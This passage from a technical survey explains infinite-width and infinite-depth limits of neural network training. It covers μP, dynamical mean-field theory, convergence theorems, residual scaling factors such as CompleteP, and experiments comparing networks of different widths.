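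This argument never mixes two distributions of weights, so it works even when the risk is not convex in the distribution. However, it requires the neurons to remain diverse during training. Pham and Nguyen assume that at the start of training, the incoming weights of each layer's neurons, viewed as functions of the labels of the neurons in the layer below, come arbitrarily close to every square-integrable function. They assume the same of the outgoing weights.

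Running the training equations backwards shows that this diversity persists. For any weights a neuron might have at time T, the backward equations give the starting weights that lead to them. Some neurons start close to those values, so they end up close to the chosen weights at time T. Diversity therefore holds at every finite time, which is enough for the proof, as in Chizat and Bach's argument about a ring of neurons.

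Developers initialise networks with independent weights, which violate the assumption because, for any pattern of first-layer activations, they average out to the same input for every second-layer neuron. For second-layer neurons to compute different things, their weights must vary systematically with what the first-layer neurons compute. For example, one second-layer neuron might give large weights to first-layer neurons that respond to the left half of an image, and another to those that respond to the right half.

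The theorem also requires bounded activation functions, such as tanh, in the hidden layers, and it gives no convergence rate. For finite networks, Pham and Nguyen take the step size to zero first, then the widths to infinity, and then the training time to infinity, so the result does not establish the width needed to reach a given risk.

### The maximal update parameterisation

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, kept independent initial weights but changed their scale. If we absorb the factors in front of the sums into the weights, dividing by N in every layer makes all weights after the first layer start at a size of about 1/N. Yang and Hu keep this size only for the output weights and start the middle weights larger, at about 1/√N, as in the kernel limit.

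Suppose N = 10,000, so the middle weights start at about 0.01 in magnitude. A pre-activation in the next layer is a sum of 10,000 terms with random signs, so its typical size is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, and the signal no longer shrinks. Now let training change each weight by 0.0001. These changes line up with the activations instead of having random signs, so their effects add up to 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. A 1% change in each weight therefore changes the pre-activation by as much as its original size.

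The small output weights make this possible, as Yang and Hu illustrate with a network that has two hidden layers and no activation function. Suppose the first layer's activations hⱼ are of order one, the output weights are Vᵢ, and we train only the middle weights, for one step with learning rate η. If the derivative of the loss is of order one, the weight Wᵢⱼ changes by about ηVᵢhⱼ. The pre-activation of neuron i then changes by about ηVᵢ Σⱼ hⱼ², or ηNVᵢ, and the output changes by about ηN Σᵢ Vᵢ².

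Under the standard scaling, which deep-learning software uses by default, each Vᵢ has size 1/√N. The sum of their squares is then about 1, so the output changes by ηN. To keep this change of order one, η must be at most 1/N. The pre-activations then change by only 1/√N, or 0.01 for N = 10,000, which leads to the kernel limit.

If each Vᵢ has size 1/N instead, the sum of squares is about 1/N. The output changes by η and the pre-activations by about η. With η = 1, both changes are of order one at any width.

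The other layers need different learning rates. The gradient of an input weight is of order 1/N, and a first-layer neuron sums only d inputs, so small changes cannot accumulate over N terms and the learning rate must be proportional to N. The output weights have gradients of order one but should change by only about 1/N, so their rate is proportional to 1/N.

*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules for four scalings. Each cell below gives the variance of the initial weights, then the learning rate. The constant η does not depend on N, and the table leaves out factors that depend on d.

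| Weights | Standard | Kernel limit | Mean-field in every layer | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1; η/N | 1; η | 1; ηN | 1; ηN |
| Middle | 1/N; η/N | 1/N; η/N | 1/N²; η | 1/N; η |
| Output | 1/N; η/N | 1/N; η/N | 1/N²; η/N | 1/N²; η/N |

The last two columns differ only in the initial variance of the middle weights. A network with one hidden layer has no middle weights, so μP and the mean-field scaling are the same for it. For deeper networks, Hajjar and colleagues found that after one large step, the mean-field network follows the same path as a μP network with its initial middle weights subtracted.

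### Either features or a kernel

Yang and Hu derived μP by classifying all scalings in which the factor in front of each layer, the size of its initial weights, and the learning rate are powers of N. They keep only the stable and non-trivial scalings, in which the hidden signals start at order one, nothing explodes during training, and the output changes.

Each of these scalings has an exponent r such that training changes the activations in the last hidden layer by about N^(−r). If r = 0, the network learns features, and if r is positive, the infinitely wide network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel. Every scaling leads to exactly one of these two behaviours. Both the kernel scaling and the standard scaling with a learning rate of order 1/N have r = ½.

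Among the stable scalings, μP is the only one in which every layer's weights change as much as stability allows and the initial output weights also contribute to the change in the output. In other feature-learning scalings, some layers may hardly contribute. For example, with small output weights and the input layer's learning rate left at η, the first hidden layer stays almost fixed while later layers learn.

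The proof of the classification assumes a tanh activation function or a smooth approximation to ReLU. Some such condition is necessary, because in a linear network with one hidden layer where only the first layer trains, the features change even though the kernel is fixed. The classification also keeps the number of training steps fixed as N grows, so it does not describe changes that take longer to appear as the width increases.

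Yang and Hu computed the limits with a method called Tensor Programs. In a wide network, the entries of each activation vector behave like independent draws from a single distribution at every step of training. The method gives rules for updating this distribution after each matrix multiplication and each application of σ. It must also track correlations, because the same random matrix multiplies activations in the forward pass and, transposed, error signals in the backward pass.

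For linear networks with one hidden layer, the calculation is simple enough to run exactly, because the infinitely wide network behaves like a finite one with specially chosen initial weights and a width equal to the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. Yang and Hu used this to train infinitely wide Word2Vec models, which represent words by vectors. The feature-learning limit answered word analogies better than the kernel limit and better than finite networks, which approached it as they widened. It also separated the vectors for US cities from those for states, whereas in the kernel limit these vectors remained essentially random.

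In another test, using networks with two hidden ReLU layers on CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/N under the standard scaling but stayed constant under μP. Because of this property, developers could later tune learning rates on narrow networks and reuse them on wide ones.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

The Tensor Programs rules determine the limit step by step, but each step depends on all the previous ones, and evaluating the rules directly can take time exponential in the number of steps. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) used methods from statistical physics to derive an equivalent description, called dynamical mean-field theory.

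The theory does not follow individual weights. For each hidden layer ℓ, it follows two averages over the layer's neurons:

Φ_ℓ(x, t; x′, s) = average of σ(h(x, t)) · σ(h(x′, s)),

G_ℓ(x, t; x′, s) = average of g(x, t) · g(x′, s).

Here h(x, t) is a neuron's pre-activation for input x at time t, and g(x, t) is the corresponding gradient of the output, rescaled to be of order one. Φ measures how similarly the layer responds to two inputs at two moments in training. Φ keeps its initial value in the kernel limit but changes if the network learns features.

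Together, the two averages determine the tangent kernel at each time. The weights between layers ℓ and ℓ + 1 contribute the product of Φ_ℓ and G_(ℓ+1) at equal times. The output follows the same equation as in the kernel limit, but with a kernel K that changes during training.

The theory closes the equations by describing the history of a typical neuron. The neuron's pre-activation has a random Gaussian part, which comes from the initial weights and has correlations given by Φ in the layer below. It also has a part that accumulates through training and depends on the network's past errors, on Φ, and on the neuron's own past gradients. The gradients have a similar form, but the correlations of their Gaussian part are given by G in the layer above. Φ and G determine the distribution of neuron histories, and averages over these histories must reproduce Φ and G.

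Bordelon and Pehlevan solve this loop by repeated sampling. They guess the averages, simulate many random neuron histories, compute new averages from them, and repeat until the values stop changing. The running time is polynomial in the number of examples and steps, but the method still takes a lot of computation. With n training examples and T time steps, each average is a table with nT rows and nT columns. Such a table has 25 million entries for 50 examples and 100 steps, and 10¹² entries for 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps. The calculation needs two of these tables for every hidden layer.

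*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) notes that the equations have closed-form solutions for deep linear networks, while nonlinear networks need numerical approximation. It also reports that the theory matched both the loss and the changing kernels in experiments with deep linear networks and with wide convolutional networks on two classes of CIFAR images.

According to *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), the theory characterises feature learning only implicitly, through equations that the averages must satisfy. Even a solution to these equations does not directly show what features a network has learned.

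The theory also gives no general guarantee that training succeeds. Let λ(t) be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training set at time t. As in the kernel limit, the training loss falls at a relative rate of at least 2λ(t)/n, but here λ(t) depends on the whole history of training. If λ(t) shrinks to zero quickly enough, the loss can level off above zero, and the general form of the equations does not rule this out.

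### Global minima under μP

Chen, Yang and colleagues proved part of what is missing. In an infinitely wide μP network, the hidden activations for different training inputs remain linearly independent after any number of gradient descent steps, even though all of them may have changed substantially.

Because of this property, gradient descent can stop only where the network fits all the training data. Each step changes the output weights by a sum over the training examples, in which each example's last-layer activations are multiplied by its error. If the weights have stopped moving, this sum is zero. Since the activations are linearly independent, every error must then be zero.

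The proof works through the layers one at a time. At each step, the initial random matrix of a layer acts on the latest change in the activations below it and produces a new Gaussian component. The correlations of these components match those of the changes below, so independence in one layer carries over to the next. The activation function must be smooth and must not make different inputs collapse onto each other. Sigmoids, tanh and SiLU meet these conditions, but ReLU does not. No two training inputs may be at right angles, and certain coincidences between their inner products must not occur. Both conditions hold with probability one for data from a continuous distribution.

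Linear independence makes λ(t) positive at every finite time but does not keep it above a fixed positive value, so the theorem does not show that the loss converges to zero. The theorem assumes that the weights stop changing at some finite time, whereas weights in ordinary gradient descent usually approach a limit without reaching it. In that limit, the activations could become linearly dependent.

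Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the theorem on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 8 to 4,096, trained for 1,000 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars. As the width increased, the features hardly changed under the standard scaling and became nearly dependent under the mean-field scaling. Only μP produced features that changed a lot and remained diverse. However, independence is easy to maintain with only ten images, and diversity gradually declined with width when they replaced SiLU with tanh.

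### A theorem for finite deep networks with noise

In October 2026, Tsipory and colleagues proved that, with noise and weight decay, the expected training loss of a finite deep network falls exponentially to a floor. The result does not assume that training stops or that the weights stay near their initial values.

The proof needs the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel to stay large while the weights move. For random initial weights, the probability p that it is too small is at most about e^(−cN/(n log n)), where c is a constant. Training changes the distribution of the weights, which could raise this probability. An inequality inspired by the second law of thermodynamics limits the increase, because noisy training can move the distribution only a limited distance from its starting point. Roughly, an event with probability p at the start has probability at most p^(1/β) later. For this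 bound to remain small, N must be larger than βn, up to logarithmic factors.

More noise (a smaller β) therefore makes the kernel easier to control but raises the loss floor. For deep networks under the standard or kernel scaling, the floor is of order n²/β, plus a term that is negligible if the width is large enough. Reaching a loss of δ therefore requires β to be at least of order n²/δ, and N to be at least of order n³/δ. For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives β = 10⁵ and N = 10⁷. With a single hidden layer and the standard scaling, the floor is only n/β, so β = 1,000 and N = 10⁵ are enough.

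These widths are larger than those in proofs without noise. Tsipory and colleagues cite a result for deep networks that requires a width of order n², or 10,000 in this example, but in that result the weights stay close to their initial values. They think their own width requirement for deep networks could be reduced.

They argue that β must be at least of order n in any theorem this general. Noisy training is known to give nearly the same loss on new data as on the training set when β is much smaller than n. If the network could also fit arbitrary labels at that noise level, it would predict random labels on new examples, which is impossible.

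The theorem treats the depth as a constant, so it does not show how the required width grows with the number of layers. It assumes smooth activation functions, with a bounded one in the last hidden layer, and training inputs that are distinct enough for the kernel to separate them. For networks with one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues also proved that the loss can reach zero with high probability if the noise is switched off after a while. They expect this to extend to deeper networks.

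They tested whether training is lazy in this setting by measuring the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, which stays almost constant in lazy training. In their experiment its direction changed substantially when the noise was on, and the linearised network did not fully reproduce the training dynamics. But the experiment used a network with one hidden layer, so it gives no direct evidence about deep ones. A changing Jacobian is also weak evidence that a network has learned useful features, because noise and weight decay would gradually replace the initial random weights even without any data.

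Tsipory and colleagues could not extend their proof to the mean-field scaling, so their theorem covers only scalings whose infinite-width limit under noiseless training is a fixed kernel.

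## Networks whose depth is not small beside their width

The infinite-width limits of deep networks keep the number of layers L fixed while the width N goes to infinity, which leaves out an effect that matters in networks of realistic shape. Each layer distorts the signal by a small random amount, which shrinks as the layer gets wider but accumulates over the layers. In an ordinary fully connected network, the total distortion depends on L/N, which goes to zero in these limits. Residual networks, the basis of most large models, avoid most of this build-up if each layer's contribution has the right scale.

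### Small random factors that multiply

Consider a random ReLU network with N neurons in each layer, no biases, and Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 2/N. Let x be the vector of activations in one layer and |x|² the sum of their squares. Given x, each pre-activation in the next layer is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v = 2|x|²/N, and ReLU sets it to zero with probability 1/2. The expected squared activation is therefore v/2 = |x|²/N.

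The fourth power of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v averages 3v², so the fourth power of the activation averages half of that, or 6|x|⁴/N². The squared activation averages |x|²/N, so its variance is 6|x|⁴/N² − |x|⁴/N² = 5|x|⁴/N² for each neuron. Over N independent neurons, the new sum of squares has mean |x|² and variance 5|x|⁴/N.

Each layer thus multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N. The distribution of this factor does not depend on x, so the factors of different layers are independent. If e is small, log(1 + e) is about e − e²/2, so the logarithm of one factor has mean −5/(2N) and variance 5/N. After L layers, the logarithm of the squared length has changed by a random amount with mean −5L/(2N) and variance 5L/N. For L = 100 this gives:

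| Width N | Variance of the logarithm | Median factor | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.009 to 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.38 to 1.6 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for N = 100 are rough because the standard deviation of a single layer's factor is then 22%, which is not very small. For example, the square of the total factor has an exact average of 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131, while the approximation gives e⁵ ≈ 148. The average of the total factor is exactly 1 at every width. At N = 100, most random draws of the weights shrink the signal a great deal, and a few enlarge it enough to keep the average at 1.

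Hanin and Nica (2018) proved in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* that the logarithm is approximately Gaussian with this mean and variance. The result also holds for non-Gaussian weights whose distribution is symmetric around zero, has finite moments and gives no single value positive probability. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/N over the layers replaces L/N, so one layer of 10 neurons adds as much variance as 100 layers of 1,000 neurons each.

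The same result applies to gradients. At the start of training, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by one random matrix per layer, and each neuron passes the signal on with probability ½. Hanin and Nica showed that the neurons' on-off states behave as if they were independent, even though each layer's input depends on the layers below. If L/N is large, most gradients are therefore too small to be useful and a few are very large, which is known as the vanishing and exploding gradient problem.

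### The order of the limits

If the width N goes to infinity first, the logarithm tends to 0 at every fixed depth L and stays there as L grows. If the depth goes to infinity first, the logarithm keeps drifting down by about 5/(2N) per layer, so the signal vanishes. The two limits therefore do not commute. If both grow in a fixed ratio, the logarithm remains random, with variance 5L/N. An infinite-width theory of such a network is accurate only if L is much smaller than N.

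Li, Nica and Roy (2022) studied joint limits of depth and width in *The Neural Covariance SDE*. They made the activation function closer to linear as the network grew, which keeps different inputs distinguishable after many layers. In their limit, the covariance between the hidden signals for different inputs is random and changes from layer to layer according to a stochastic differential equation. Their result describes networks at initialisation, not during training.

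### A kernel that stays random and moves

In the kernel limit, the tangent kernel K is the same for every random draw of the weights and does not change during training. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that both properties fail if depth and width grow together. For a ReLU network, the average of K(x, x)², divided by the square of the average of K(x, x), is of order

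e^(5L/N),

up to constant factors. If L/N stays fixed, the kernel therefore still varies between random draws, however large the network.

They also calculated how much one step of SGD on the example x changes K(x, x). Relative to the average kernel, and per unit of learning rate, the average change is of order

(L²/(Nd)) · e^(5L/N),

where d is the input dimension. With d = 100 and N = 1,000, this is about 0.0001 for 3 layers and 0.16 for 100 layers, ignoring constants. A deep network can thus change its kernel noticeably under a scaling that makes shallow networks of the same width lazy.

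A larger L/N also makes gradients unstable, so it is not necessarily better. Hanin and Nica conjectured a useful middle range, where L/N is small but not negligible and the kernel can adapt to the data without training becoming unstable. Their calculation covers only the first training step and a single example, so it does not show that the change in the kernel helps the network learn.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) develops this idea by treating L/N as small and expanding in powers of it. The first term is the infinite-width kernel prediction, and the next contains the leading effects of finite width, including the change of the kernel during training. For the exponential above, the first two terms of such an expansion are close to the exact value at L/N = 0.1, where they give 1.5 compared with e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. They are far too small at L/N = 1, where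 they give 6 compared with e^5 ≈ 148.

For networks that are not very deep, the first correction can be accurate even at small widths. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) computes it for arbitrary inputs using diagrams from particle physics, and the results match the statistics of randomly drawn networks at widths of about 20 and above. The paper also proves that for ReLU the values K(x, x) need no correction. This agrees with Hanin and Nica's formula for the average of K(x, x), which does not contain the width, although individual networks still vary around that average.

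### Adding to a running sum

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running sum instead of replacing the signal:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + c · F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)).

In a residual network, layer ℓ adds cF_ℓ(x) to its input x, where F_ℓ is a small network called a residual block and c is a fixed factor. Suppose the blocks have independent random weights and each block's output is as long a vector as its input. The output is then nearly perpendicular to the input, so each layer multiplies the expected squared length of x by 1 + c². Over L = 100 layers, the expected squared length grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ if c = 1, about 2.7 if c = 1/√L, and 1.01 if c = 1/L.

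The factor c also controls the random fluctuations. With c = 1/√L, only the part of the block's output that lies along the running sum changes the sum's squared length to first order. This part is about 1/√(LN) times as long as the sum, so it changes the squared length by a fraction with variance 4/(LN). Over L layers, the variances add up to 4/N, which does not depend on the depth. For N = L = 100, the variance of the logarithm of the squared length is thus of order 0.04, compared with 5 for the network without a running sum.

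The two scalings lead to different infinite-depth limits. With c = 1/√L, the random contributions form a random walk whose total is of order one, and the signal follows a stochastic differential equation in the continuous depth s = ℓ/L, which runs from 0 to 1. With c = 1/L, the random contributions add up to only order 1/√L, so an infinitely deep network passes its input through unchanged at the start of training. But training can change the signal in the same direction at many layers, and L such contributions of order 1/L add up to order one. The signal then changes smoothly with depth and follows an ordinary differential equation.

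Hayou and Yang (2023) proved that the width and depth limits commute for randomly initialised residual networks with c = 1/√L. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to signals and gradients together, for blocks with a single weight matrix. They showed that the squared Wasserstein distance between the distribution of a neuron's values and its limit is at most 1/N + 1/L times a constant that does not depend on N or L, so both can go to infinity in any order.

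The position of the activation function also matters. If the block applies ReLU after multiplying by its weights, it never adds a negative number, so its contributions cannot cancel. The L contributions, each of order 1/√L, then add up to order √L. Yao and colleagues prove that the hidden values can diverge as the network gets deeper. Blocks that apply the activation function first, as those in their bound do, don't have this problem.

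### Does reusing the weights matter?

Backpropagation reuses the forward weights, so gradients and activations are correlated, which complicates the limiting equations. Yao and colleagues proved that, at the start of training, replacing the backward matrices with independent copies produces a mean-square change of order 1/N in each gradient, whatever the depth.

After one step of SGD, this approximation fails even at infinite width. Suppose the gradient g arrives at a layer with weights W. Backpropagation multiplies g by the transpose Wᵀ, and SGD uses the result to update the layers below, so their activations change partly along Wᵀg. The next forward pass multiplies this change by W, which produces the term WWᵀg. This term does not average out, because it has a large component along g.

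Yao and colleagues calculated that, with c = 1/√L, this coupling contributes only order 1/L² per layer, while the ordinary effect of training is of order 1/L. Over L layers, the coupling would then add up to order 1/L and vanish with depth. They concluded that the limiting equations for training can use independent backward weights. They tested this by training networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10 images and comparing ordinary training with a version in which the backward pass started from its own random weights. The loss curves agreed closely for residual networks with the factor 1/√L, even at moderate depth, but not for networks without it.

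The general conclusion fails for a linear network, where it is easy to check. Suppose the blocks have no activation function and only their weights train. At depth s, the squared size of the signal is e^s and that of the gradient is e^(1−s), relative to their starting values. By the chain rule, the first small training step changes the output in proportion to the average of their product over depth, which is e ≈ 2.72. If the gradients travel back through independent weights, they match the true gradients only in the part that comes unchanged from the output, whose squared size is 1. The average then falls to e − 1 ≈ 1.72, and the difference does not vanish as L grows.

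The discrepancy arises because the formula of Yao and colleagues includes only the update of the layer directly below. The gradients of all the earlier layers have also passed through Wᵀ, and together their updates are about L times as large. The close agreement of the loss curves therefore does not show that the coupling is negligible. Dynamical mean-field theory tracks such correlations through additional quantities called response functions, but its derivation for deep residual networks with this scaling is not rigorous.

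### Choosing the scale in language models

The factor 1/√L has another disadvantage when a block contains more than one weight matrix, as the blocks of a transformer do. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, illustrate it with blocks that multiply a single number h by two weights:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + c · w₂w₁h_ℓ.

If training changes the weights w₁ and w₂ by δ₁ and δ₂, the block's contribution changes by c(w₂δ₁ + w₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₂)h_ℓ. For the whole network's signal to change by order one, each of the L layers should contribute a change of order 1/L.

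Suppose L = 100 and w₁, w₂ and h_ℓ are of order one. With c = 1/√L = 0.1, the weights can change by only about 0.1. The first two terms then contribute about 0.01 each, but the product δ₁δ₂ contributes only 0.001, and its relative share goes to zero as the depth increases. The block therefore behaves like its linearisation, so training is lazy within each block. With c = 1/L = 0.01, the weights can change by order one, and all three terms are of order 0.01. Blocks with a single weight matrix, such as those of Yao and colleagues, are already linear in their weights, so they have no product term to lose.

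Dey and colleagues report that earlier researchers disagreed about which factor works better. One group recommended 1/√L and argued that no factor would let developers reuse the best learning rate at other depths, while another found that 1/L led to better learning in very deep networks. Dey and colleagues compared the two factors in transformer language models with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens (word fragments). The best learning rate and the best scale of the initial weights stayed nearly the same at every depth only with 1/L. They call this scaling CompleteP, which keeps μP's rules for width and adds depth-dependent rules for the optimiser.

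They then trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, on 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the loss on held-out text for the largest size in two shapes, and how much the computation needed to reach a given loss changed relative to μP without a depth factor.

| Scaling | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| μP, no depth factor | 2.302 | 2.386 |
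| 1/√L | 2.326 (19.6% more computation) | 2.417 (23.7% more) |
| 1/L (CompleteP) | 2.286 (11.8% less) | 2.330 (34.4% less) |

The factor 1/√L did worse than no depth factor, so a scaling that keeps signals stable at the start of training does not necessarily train well. The factor 1/L roughly halved the penalty for the very deep shape, from 0.084 to 0.044. It also widened the range of shapes that came within 1% of the best loss. At this size, a model only about 12 times as wide as it was deep did so, whereas under μP the ratio had to be at least 39.

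These experiments do not directly test an infinite-depth limit, because the theory keeps the number of training tokens fixed and the larger models in the table trained on more data. The learning rate also mattered less in these longer runs than in the runs with 300 million tokens. But CompleteP still had the lowest loss when Dey and colleagues trained smaller models on 200 tokens per parameter.

### Depth as hidden width

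With the factor 1/L, greater depth can bring a network closer to its infinite-width limit. A residual network has two widths. The embedding dimension S is the length of the running sum, and N is the number of hidden neurons in each block. Each hidden neuron takes the running sum as input and adds to it a vector scaled by 1/(LN).

Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that if S is fixed and L goes to infinity, training converges to the same limit whatever N does, even if each layer has one neuron (N = 1). The running sum changes by about 1/L from one layer to the next, so neurons in neighbouring layers receive almost the same input. Ten successive layers with one neuron each therefore act much like a single layer with ten neurons. In the limit, each depth s has its own distribution of neurons, and the running sum changes at a rate given by their average output.

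After a fixed number of training steps, the error is at most of order

1/L + 1/√(LN).

The first term comes from replacing continuous depth with L steps. The second is the sampling error of a network with LN neurons, so the product LN acts as an effective width. Chizat compares this to SGD, with 1/L corresponding to the learning rate and N to the batch size.

He tested the bound on a small problem with ten examples, using tanh neurons and 100 steps of gradient descent, which brought the loss close to zero. The measured errors closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LN). This formula gives an error of 0.024 for 100 layers of one neuron each, and 0.004 for 100 layers of 100 neurons each.

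In practice S is large too, and the second term of the bound then becomes √(S/(LN)). If N and S are equal, this term is 1/√L, so adding layers reduces the error. In the random ReLU network without a running sum, by contrast, adding layers takes the network further from its infinite-width limit.

Chizat also worked out what happens if the initial output weights of the blocks are larger. The critical scale for the product of the fixed factor and the typical output weight is √S/(LN). At this scale, updates to each hidden neuron's own weights can change its response to a given input by order one. Well above it, the blocks become lazy, as they do with 1/√L in the experiments of Dey and colleagues. At a still larger scale, the random contributions no longer average out and the limit is again a diffusion. Well below the critical scale, the neurons learn, but those in the same layer with the same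 initial input weights stay identical, so the features are less diverse.

### When all three sizes grow

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let the embedding dimension go to infinity as well. For blocks with one hidden layer at the critical scale, they proved that the error after a fixed number of steps is at most of order

1/L + √(S/(LN)) + 1/√S.

The last term appears because averages over the S entries of the running sum are still random when S is finite. Ignoring constants, the three terms are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03 for a network with L = 100, N = 4,000 and S = 1,000.

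If N and S grow in proportion, the bound becomes 1/√L + 1/√S. Width and depth can then go to infinity in any order, both at initialization and during training. Earlier rigorous results on training took the width to infinity first and then the depth.

The limits can still fail to commute if the blocks are too narrow relative to the running sum. In experiments, Chaintron and colleagues observed a different limit when S/(LN) approached a positive number instead of zero. They note that S/(LN) is small in common architectures. In the Llama 3 language models, N is three to four times S, and S/(LN) falls as the models get larger.

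The bound also suggests how to divide a fixed number of parameters among the three sizes. A network has about P = 2LNS parameters, and the bound is smallest if S grows as P^(1/3) and LN as P^(2/3). The error then falls as P^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. In experiments with 50 layers, the error in the running sum closely followed the predicted rate. The error in the network's output was smaller, and Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that the middle term for this error is S/(LN), without the square root. If so, halving the error would take 32 times as many parameters, and N and S should both grow as the square of the depth. Developers already tend to increase width faster than depth. However, the calculation concerns only how close a network is to its limit, not how well it performs.

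### Failures that remain

Residual connections with a suitable scaling factor prevent signals from exploding at the start of training and remove the randomness that grows with L/N. Long training is harder to control. The constants in the bound of Chaintron and colleagues grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and the number of examples. A language model trains for many thousands of steps, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for it. The constants may be far larger than necessary, since Chizat's small networks stayed close to the limit until they had nearly fitted their data.

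Instability can also return during training. Chizat's theorem for large S requires gradient clipping, which caps unusually large values in the gradient calculation. When S/(LN) was large in his experiments, errors sometimes grew very large as they compounded from layer to layer. He believes such an explosion always has a tiny chance of happening, which would make it impossible to bound the average error without stronger clipping.

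The theorems require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. They also require hidden blocks at least roughly as wide as the running sum, though Chizat expects that this width condition could be relaxed to a bound on S/(LN). His analysis extends to attention blocks, with the number of attention heads in the role of N, if the size of each head stays fixed. The Llama 3.1 models meet this condition, with a head size of 128 at every scale.

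None of these results shows that training reaches a low loss. Chizat points out that the loss is convex in the distribution of neurons for networks with one hidden layer, but not for residual networks.

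## Predictions of the limits compared with trained networks

The proven bounds on the gap between a finite deep network and its infinite-width limit are too loose to show how close real networks come to the limit, so researchers have trained networks of many widths and compared them. Under μP, the scaling that lets every layer learn features, wide networks of different widths behave almost identically on simple tasks and early in training, but their behavior diverges on harder tasks and in longer runs. The usual limits also hold the amount of training data fixed as the width grows, whereas developers increase both.

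### Agreement across widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and transformer language models at many widths under μP. They could not train infinitely wide networks, so they checked whether the networks' behaviour approached that of the widest one as width increased. Width here means the number of channels in a convolutional layer or the dimension of a transformer's residual stream. The table shows the approximate width above which the loss curves stopped depending on width.

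| Data | Network | Width | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | Residual | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Residual | 512 | Four passes, with random alterations to the images |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Transformer | 4,000 | One pass |

Developers use widths like these in practice. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, comes in widths of up to 12,288.

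Two networks can have the same loss and still make different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues also compared outputs on individual test examples. On all three datasets, a network's score for the correct answer approached the widest network's score as width increased.

The hidden layers were also similar across widths. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m, the pre-activations in the last block were Gaussian at the start of training and clearly non-Gaussian at the end, with nearly the same final distribution at every width. In the kernel limit, they would have stayed Gaussian. In the transformers, the attention matrices, which record how strongly each position in a text draws on the others, also converged. Vyas and colleagues did not find this consistency across widths under the kernel scaling.

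These experiments suggest that a feature-learning limit exists and that networks of ordinary width can be close to it. The experiments do not compare the networks with a solution of the limit's equations. Dynamical mean-field theory provides such equations, but its correlation tables would be impossibly large for millions of examples.

### Why narrow networks fall behind

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss of narrow networks matched that of wider ones at first, then fell more slowly. This slowdown came later in wider networks. The width needed to match the limit therefore grows with training time.

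Part of the gap comes from the random initial weights. Networks that start from different weights learn slightly different functions, and the variance of their outputs is proportional to 1/N. Ensembling, which averages the outputs of several networks, divides this variance by the number of networks. Vyas and colleagues use "bias" to mean the gap that remains between a large ensemble and an infinitely wide network.

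In narrow networks the bias was much larger than the variance, so a single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrower ones. The bias was larger on harder tasks.

To explain the bias, Vyas and colleagues cite Bordelon and Pehlevan's *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field Neural Networks* (2023), which extends dynamical mean-field theory to finite widths and calculates how a finite network's tangent kernel differs from its infinite-width limit. The kernel of a network with N neurons per layer varies between runs by about 1/√N, and its average over runs differs from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/N. Ensembling averages out the variation between runs but leaves the shift in the average.

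Vyas and colleagues examined the effect of this shift in lazy networks that learned a quadratic function of five inputs. As in the kernel limit, the error split into components that each decayed at their own rate. The rates hardly depended on the width, but in narrow networks more of the target lay in the slow components.

For example, suppose the error has a fast component that decays as e^(−t) and a slow one that decays as e^(−0.1t). The slow component accounts for 10% of the initial squared error in a wide network and 15% in a narrow one. If both losses start at 1, they are still close at t = 0.5, at 0.42 and 0.45. At t = 10 they are 0.014 and 0.020, so the narrow network's loss is 50% higher. A small difference in the kernel can therefore be hard to see early in training and obvious later.

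The final kernels of residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m showed the same pattern, with similar rates at every width but a less favourable split in narrow networks. This suggests that the calculation may also help describe networks that learn features, but it assumes a fixed kernel, and the kernels of these networks changed during training.

Networks of different widths also differed more when Vyas and colleagues reused the training data. With many passes over 200,000 images, the training loss still depended on width even in the widest networks they could train, although the test loss converged. When they trained on 50,000 images and made half of the labels noisy, some ensembles of narrow networks did better on test images than ensembles of wider ones.

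### Tuning small networks to train large ones

The best-known practical use of infinite-width theory is choosing hyperparameters, settings that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate. Tuning them means training the same model many times, which takes too much compute for the largest models, so developers would rather tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one.

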